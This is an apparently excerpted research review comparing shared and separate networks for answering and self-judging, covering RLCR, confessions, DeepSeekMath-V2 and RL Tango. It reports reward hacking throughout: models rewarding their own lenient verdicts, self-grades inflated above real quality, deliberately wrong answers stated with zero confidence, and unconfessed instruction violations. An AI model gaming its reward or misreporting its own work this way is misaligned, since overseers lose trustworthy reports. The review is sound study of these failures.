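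Training made the model's wrong answers more convincing, which can look like the judge becoming lenient. Zhou had the frozen starting model judge wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, its false positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89, even though its weights were the same both times. Unrelated models also accepted wrong answers more often after training, with the false positive rate rising from 0.48 to 0.57 for a Llama model and from 0.76 to 0.92 for a Gemma model. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap between the approval rate and accuracy hardly changed.

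Starting accuracy may explain much of the difference between this result and Lee and Liang's. The approval rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so a model that is right 20% of the time has far more room for exploitation than a more accurate one. When Zhou let the model reason at length, its starting accuracy on a related test was 84%, and the gap between approval and accuracy after training was only about nine points.

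Changing the judging procedure also prevented the problem. Zhou had the judge work out its own answer without seeing the proposed one, then accept the proposed answer only if the two matched. With this verdict as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training. But the judge has to be good at solving the tasks it judges. In a programming test, a weak judge made slightly worse choices when it had to write its own solution first.

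### Repeated revision without training

Overconfidence can also grow without any change to the weights. Huang, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2025) had two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, answer MMLU questions, criticise their answers and revise them over several rounds. The models generally became more overconfident. Most of these experiments used only prompts, so interference cannot be the cause in those cases. After several rounds, the prompt contains the model's own earlier answers and comments, which may make the model more confident in those answers.

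The researchers also fine-tuned both models on examples of self-correction. This improved calibration in Llama 2 but worsened it in a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In the abstract, the researchers recommend recalibrating after every round, but in their results ECE was lowest when they recalibrated once, at the end.

### Interference or exploitation

If the collapse in Soft-SVeRL came from reinforcing "yes" verdicts, it was reward exploitation rather than interference, because training rewarded the judgement itself. Shared weights made the exploitation possible, but the collapse would not show that learning to answer harms judging. If training reinforced only the response tokens, the verifier's growing leniency would be interference, and each lenient verdict would have made it worse by distorting the next update.

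Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, came closest to separating the two. They had models with 7 and 8 billion parameters do a task and then grade their own work. In one condition the grade was the reward, and in another the reward came only from an outside measure. On news summaries, scored from 0 to 1, the average grade exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 in the first condition and 0.55 in the second. Making the grade the reward added about 0.37 to the gap.

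The remaining 0.55 may have a cause other than interference. Africa and Ting attribute it to overconfidence that the models already had. They also measured quality by word overlap with a reference summary, which can give a good summary a low score. Both conditions trained the grade tokens, so neither rewarded answers alone.

A cleaner experiment would start four runs from the same model, with the same prompts and number of steps:

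| Run | Source of the reward | Tokens that training adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| A | A program that checks the response | Response |
| B | A frozen copy of the starting model | Response |
| C | The current model | Response |
| D | The current model | Response and verdict |

The developer would then have every checkpoint judge the same fixed set of answers and compare AUROC and false positive rates. If judging gets worse in run A, ordinary generation training is enough to cause interference. If the damage first appears in run B, that would point to the flawed rewards, which teach the model to write convincing mistakes. If it first appears in run C, the cause is the feedback between a changing judge and its own rewards. If only run D collapses, the cause is exploitation.

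Dash and colleagues have already trained models much like those in runs A and B, as well as the one that collapsed. Having all three judge the same stored responses would be a good first test because it would take little compute. The model trained with the rule-based check reached 88.9% on IFEval, so its responses improved a great deal. Because its reward came from that check, any loss in its judging could not have come from rewarding its own verdicts.

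## Ways to train one network for both tasks

In the Soft-SVeRL run that collapsed, the model's reward depended on its own verdicts. Developers can instead train a model's judgements against an outside standard, such as an answer key or a separate grader, and still use one network for both tasks. Most experiments of this kind improved judgement with little or no loss of accuracy. None of them settles the fourth premise of the interference thesis, that separate weights would do better, because that requires comparing one network with two given equal resources.

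### One reward for answers and confidence

RLCR, the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracts the Brier score of the model's stated confidence *q* from the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model might seem able to exploit this by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which makes its calibration perfect. The researchers prove that this never pays. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward simplifies to:

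$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term disappears when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the probability that the answer is right, so honest confidence maximizes the reward for any answer. The reward is then *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. A deliberate mistake with zero confidence earns 0, while an honest guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09.

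Some other scoring rules lack this property. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest report scores below zero on average whenever the answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, so a deliberate mistake scores higher. The researchers tested both versions on a guessing game with five options and very little information. The logarithmic version learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero, compared with 34.4% for the Brier version. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs, the logarithmic version did not collapse but was 2.6 points less accurate than the Brier version.

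The proof shows that one reward can favour both accuracy and calibration. It doesn't involve weights, so it would hold equally if one network wrote the answer and another stated the confidence. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best solution.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B either on HotpotQA questions, many with some of the necessary paragraphs removed, or on 15,000 mathematics problems. They compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR, and with RLVR plus a separate judge, a second copy of the base model fine-tuned to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. Each table cell gives accuracy, AUROC and ECE.

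| Method | HotpotQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7%, 0.54, 0.53 | 56.1%, 0.56, 0.39 |
| RLVR | 63.0%, 0.50, 0.37 | 72.9%, 0.47, 0.26 |
| RLVR with a separate judge | 63.0%, 0.66, 0.07 | 72.9%, 0.78, 0.10 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.69, 0.03 | 72.7%, 0.67, 0.10 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point on either task and made the model's stated confidence much better calibrated. Calibration was also better on six datasets that the HotpotQA models had not trained on, where RLCR had an ECE of 0.21 and RLVR had 0.46. RLCR was 2.3 points more accurate than RLVR on those datasets.

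Later tests were less favourable. Ma and colleagues, and the two teams that repeated their comparison, found RLCR two to six points less accurate than GRPO on mathematics, using Qwen3-8B. The choice of model doesn't fully explain this, because the original researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, where RLCR lost only 0.9 points. But RLVR had raised that model's accuracy by only 1.6 points, so there was little improvement to lose.

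Harder problems may be part of the reason, since the later tests included difficult competition problems. For a calibrated model, raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the average reward under RLVR but only 0.03 under RLCR. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.10 under RLVR and 0.17 under RLCR. RLCR therefore rewards improvement less than RLVR does on questions the model usually gets wrong. None of the teams tested this explanation.

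The separate judge provides a rare comparison between shared and separate weights. RLCR was slightly better on HotpotQA, but the judge was clearly better at ranking answers in mathematics. RLCR matched the judge's AUROC of 0.78 after a short warm-up training on another model's critiques of 500 solutions, so the shared network had enough capacity to learn the skill.

In this comparison, the separate judge doubled the number of weights, while the RLCR model generated an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, so its HotpotQA responses averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 for RLVR. When the researchers instructed the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, slightly worse than the separate judge's 0.07. RLCR's small lead on HotpotQA may therefore come from the extra reasoning rather than from shared weights.

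### Separate rewards for separate tokens

A developer can also reward the answer and the judgement separately, applying each reward only to its own tokens, as Ma and colleagues did with DCPO. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tests the effect of this restriction by continuing to train the finished RLVR model with the calibration term alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence when the term applied to every token. When it applied only to the tokens after the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08.

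That second version still ranked answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.53 against RLCR's 0.69. The researchers suggest that RLVR may leave a model in a poor state for learning confidence, perhaps because its outputs have become less varied. If so, generation training would make judging harder to learn later, and testing the model's existing judgement would not reveal this. They also suggest that learning the two skills together improves both. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

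*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* applies a similar restriction to open-ended requests, which have no answer key. The 0-to-9 scores that the model appends to its answer are predictions of GPT-5.4's scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Like Phasic Policy Gradient, the method alternates between two phases:

1. In the reinforcement learning phase, GRPO trains the whole response on one combined reward. With *Q* for GPT-5.4's average score on the first three qualities, scaled to between 0 and 1, and *e* for the average error of the model's five predictions, the reward is 0.7*Q* + 0.3(1 − *e*/9)².
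2. In the supervised phase, the researchers replace the predictions in the model's recent responses with GPT-5.4's actual scores, and train the model only on the score tokens.

The researchers ran this cycle 15 times on 160 prompts, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. On HelpSteer2, a set of prompts with rated responses, answer quality rose from 0.644 to 0.704. The calibration measure, which has the same form as the second part of the reward, rose from 0.632 to 0.731. Using only the first phase on about 5,000 prompts gave 0.662 for quality and 0.675 for calibration. On three other benchmarks, quality rose by less than 0.01 while calibration rose by 0.04 to 0.11.

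When the researchers let the supervised phase train the whole response, quality fell on all four benchmarks. This suggests that restricting the loss to certain tokens can protect answers even though the same weights produce both the answer and the self-evaluation. The model predicted GPT-5.4's scores fairly well before any training, and the researchers conclude that their method mostly brings out an ability it already had. This supports the view that models that evaluate themselves poorly often have the relevant information but don't express it.

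Calibration here means agreement with another model's scores, which may be wrong. The methods ranked the same when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored the answers, so the model had not merely learned GPT-5.4's preferences. But each version predicted scores for its own answers, and training could have made those answers easier to predict. The researchers also ran each condition only once.

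OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a stricter separation. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a confession, a report of which instructions it should have followed and whether it did. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and this score never affected the reward for the answer, so the model was not penalized for admitting a violation.

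Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as how often it confessed. If it broke instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its violations.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader to reward both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, and their true accuracy fell, but its confessions became more accurate. One set of weights can therefore learn to give worse answers and more honest confessions at the same time. Because the confessions had their own reward, the experiment doesn't show what happens to judgement when a model is trained only on generation.

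The effect of confessions on ordinary answers is less clear. OpenAI trained a control model without them, but its announcement gives no figures for answer quality. The announcement attributes most failures to confess to ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't recognized. Self-evaluation requires finding such mistakes, whereas rewarding honesty helps a model report errors it has already detected.

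### Solving and verifying in the same training run

Verifiers became a popular way to improve mathematics results after Cobbe and other OpenAI researchers released GSM8K in 2021. The solver writes many solutions, and the developer keeps the one the verifier scores highest. These early verifiers usually gave only a numerical score. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, instead trained a language model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This let them train verification and solving with the same kind of loss:

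$$L = L_{\text{verify}} + \lambda L_{\text{solve}}$$

Both terms train the model to predict the next token, the first on verdicts and the second on correct solutions. The researchers argue that learning each task can help with the other. In their best-known result, a 9-billion-parameter verifier that reasoned before giving its verdict raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. The verifier was choosing among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, so the result shows that a model trained on solutions can still judge well, but it doesn't show that a model can judge its own solutions.

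Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, brought this idea into RLVR. The researchers reused the solutions graded during RLVR as verification examples, balancing right and wrong ones, and added the verification objective to the usual one:

$$J = J_{\text{RL}} + \lambda J_{\text{verify}}$$

Both objectives contribute to every update, a schedule that gave lower accuracy than alternating phases in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*.

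λ sets the weight on verification, and its effect depended heavily on the algorithm. With GRPO and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a higher λ raised verification accuracy from about 50% to 80% but lowered solving accuracy from about 54% to 35%. With leave-one-out PPO, which is similar to RLOO, verification improved by about the same amount, and solving was best when λ was about 1. Since the model and tasks were the same, shared weights alone cannot explain the large drop in solving accuracy under GRPO. In that case, training the model to judge also made it worse at answering, which is the reverse of interference.

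The study also contains the most direct evidence on the fourth premise. Sareen and colleagues trained a separate verifier on data logged from the same run and report that the shared verifier was about as accurate, so separate weights gave the verifier no clear advantage in this experiment. The shared network was also a better solver than one trained with leave-one-out PPO alone. Giving the shared network a separate output head for verification, instead of having it write "Yes" or "No", made it worse at both tasks.

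These small models gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first. Their verification accuracy of about 50% at the lowest λ is no better than guessing, but without a measurement from before RLVR, it isn't evidence of interference.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a much larger system to write and check mathematical proofs, where a right final answer isn't enough. They proceeded as follows:

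1. Mathematicians graded proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and reinforcement learning trained a verifier to predict the grades. A further model checked that the flaws the verifier reported were real.
2. The proof generator started from a copy of the verifier's weights.
3. The generator wrote a proof followed by an assessment of it, and the verifier graded both. The reward was 0.76 times the proof's grade plus 0.24 times the quality of the assessment.
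4. The researchers combined both skills in one set of weights, which became the starting point for the next verifier.

Under this reward, the model gets 0.24 for a worthless proof if it accurately describes the proof's flaws, and 0 if it calls the proof perfect. It gets 1 for a perfect proof that it recognises as perfect.

The researchers added the reward for assessments because of a problem that resembles interference. When they asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. If that generator had started from the verifier's weights, generation training may have damaged its judgement. But the error could also have arisen because the generator was judging its own work, in the same response, or under a different prompt from the verifier's.

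With the added reward, the final model could both write and check proofs. Using a great deal of computation to do both, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems it could not fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. When it used its own scores to choose the best of 32 attempts, a verifier rated the chosen proofs much better than average, although that verifier came from the same training process. The main experiments don't compare the shared model with separate models for writing and checking.

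### Better predictions without a reward for them

In all of these methods, some part of the training rewards the judgement directly. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, used the model's judgements without rewarding them. The model answers, predicts whether the answer will succeed, and then receives feedback. Training multiplies the usual loss on the answer by a weight:

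$$L_{\text{new}} = (1 + \alpha\,\xi)\,L_{\text{usual}}$$

Here ξ is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. With α set to 1, an unexpected success or failure counts twice as much as an expected one. The model is not trained on the prediction's own tokens, so its predictions change only because predicting and answering share weights.

The researchers applied this to a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that was already learning from its own feedback. They also tried giving extra weight to random answers and to every failed answer. The table shows results on science questions. Accuracy is averaged over training, and the last two columns cover the final five steps.

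| Answers given extra weight | Accuracy | Failures among predicted successes | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 34.2% | 35.2% |
| Random | 65.4% | 33.3% | 35.3% |
| All failures | 65.1% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| Wrongly predicted (α = 0.5) | 65.7% | 20.9% | 21.8% |

Even without the extra weights, the share of failures among predicted successes fell from 75.3% to 34.2% during training. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because that share tends to fall whenever the model gives more right answers. The comparison with random weighting is more informative, because weighting the misjudged cases gave almost the same average accuracy but far fewer wrong predictions. This suggests that training only the answers can improve self-evaluation if the training concentrates on the cases the model misjudges. The evidence would be stronger if every version had judged the same answers.

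Too much extra weight could spoil the predictions. In a multi-turn task with GRPO, setting α to 2 led the model to predict failure almost every time. Failures among predicted successes fell to 2.5%, the lowest figure for that algorithm, because the model so rarely predicted success.

### Separate networks that learn together

Using separate weights for the two tasks prevents interference between them, but each model can still influence what the other learns. *RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training a 7-billion-parameter solver and a 7-billion-parameter verifier, updating the solver three times for each verifier update. The verifier is rewarded when its verdict matches the answer key. It also judges each step of a solution, and the solver's reward combines these judgements with a check against the answer key.

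After 200 solver updates, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for ordinary GRPO. The verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in other models' solutions, compared with 32.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size. Early in development, most of the solver's first answers were wrong, so the verifier learned to reject everything, the opposite of over-acceptance, until the researchers gave right answers more weight.

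In a smaller experiment, the researchers froze one model at a time. When they froze the solver, the verifier soon stopped improving because it kept seeing the same kinds of solution. The solver did worse with a frozen verifier than with no verifier at all. The two models therefore improved each other even though they shared no weights. When a single network gets better at both tasks, some of the benefit may come from new training examples rather than shared knowledge.

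*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* trains a separate copy of Qwen3-8B as the verifier, which learns to imitate feedback written with access to a reference solution. At test time the verifier works without the reference solution, and the solver revises its work until the verifier accepts it or 20 rounds have passed. On science questions that the solver had failed in every earlier attempt, accuracy was 1.5% without verification, 2.1% when the solver checked its own work and 21.0% with the trained verifier.

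The researchers compared two judges on solutions from a solver that had already gone through RLVR on mathematics. One judge was the solver itself, the other was the original Qwen3-8B from before RLVR, and neither had been trained to judge. The solver's own feedback led to slightly higher accuracy after revision, so keeping a copy of the old weights as the judge would not have helped. If RLVR had interfered with self-evaluation, the original model's feedback should have led to higher accuracy. The difference was small, however, and accuracy after revision depends on how useful the feedback is as well as on whether the verdicts are right.

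The researchers then continued training the solver, rewarding it when its answers were right after it had used feedback to revise them. In one version the solver wrote its own feedback, and in the other a frozen copy of the trained verifier did. The table gives accuracy on the first attempt and after 20 rounds of revision.

| Training | First attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
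| Revision with its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Revision with the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The shared network achieved most of the improvement by itself. The separate verifier added another four points after revision, but unlike the self-checking model, it was trained on reference solutions. That difference could explain the whole advantage.

### Comparing one network with two at equal cost

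The study by Sareen and colleagues comes closest to the comparison that the fourth premise needs, because its separate verifier learned from the same graded solutions as the shared network, although it also added a second set of weights. The shared network matched the separate verifier with less memory, which is evidence against the premise, but only for small models and one-word verdicts. The separate judge in *Beyond Binary Rewards* gives a less direct comparison, because it had different training from RLCR as well as extra weights.

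The other studies each lack one side of the comparison. The main experiments in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, *DeepSeekMath-V2* and *Prospective Hindsight* have no separate judge with the same training, and OpenAI reports none in its announcement about confessions. *RL Tango* has separate networks but no single network that receives both rewards.

A comparison between one shared network and a separate solver and judge can match the number of weights, the computation used in training or the computation used when the model runs. Adding a separate judge does not have to double any of these. In the experiments on self-trained verification, an 8-billion-parameter solver reached 26.4% on hard mathematics problems with a 4-billion-parameter verifier, close to the 27.4% it reached with an 8-billion-parameter one. A fair experiment could therefore compare one large network with a solver and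 a smaller judge that together have as many weights. Both systems would need the same graded solutions, the same total training computation and the same number of reasoning tokens before each verdict.
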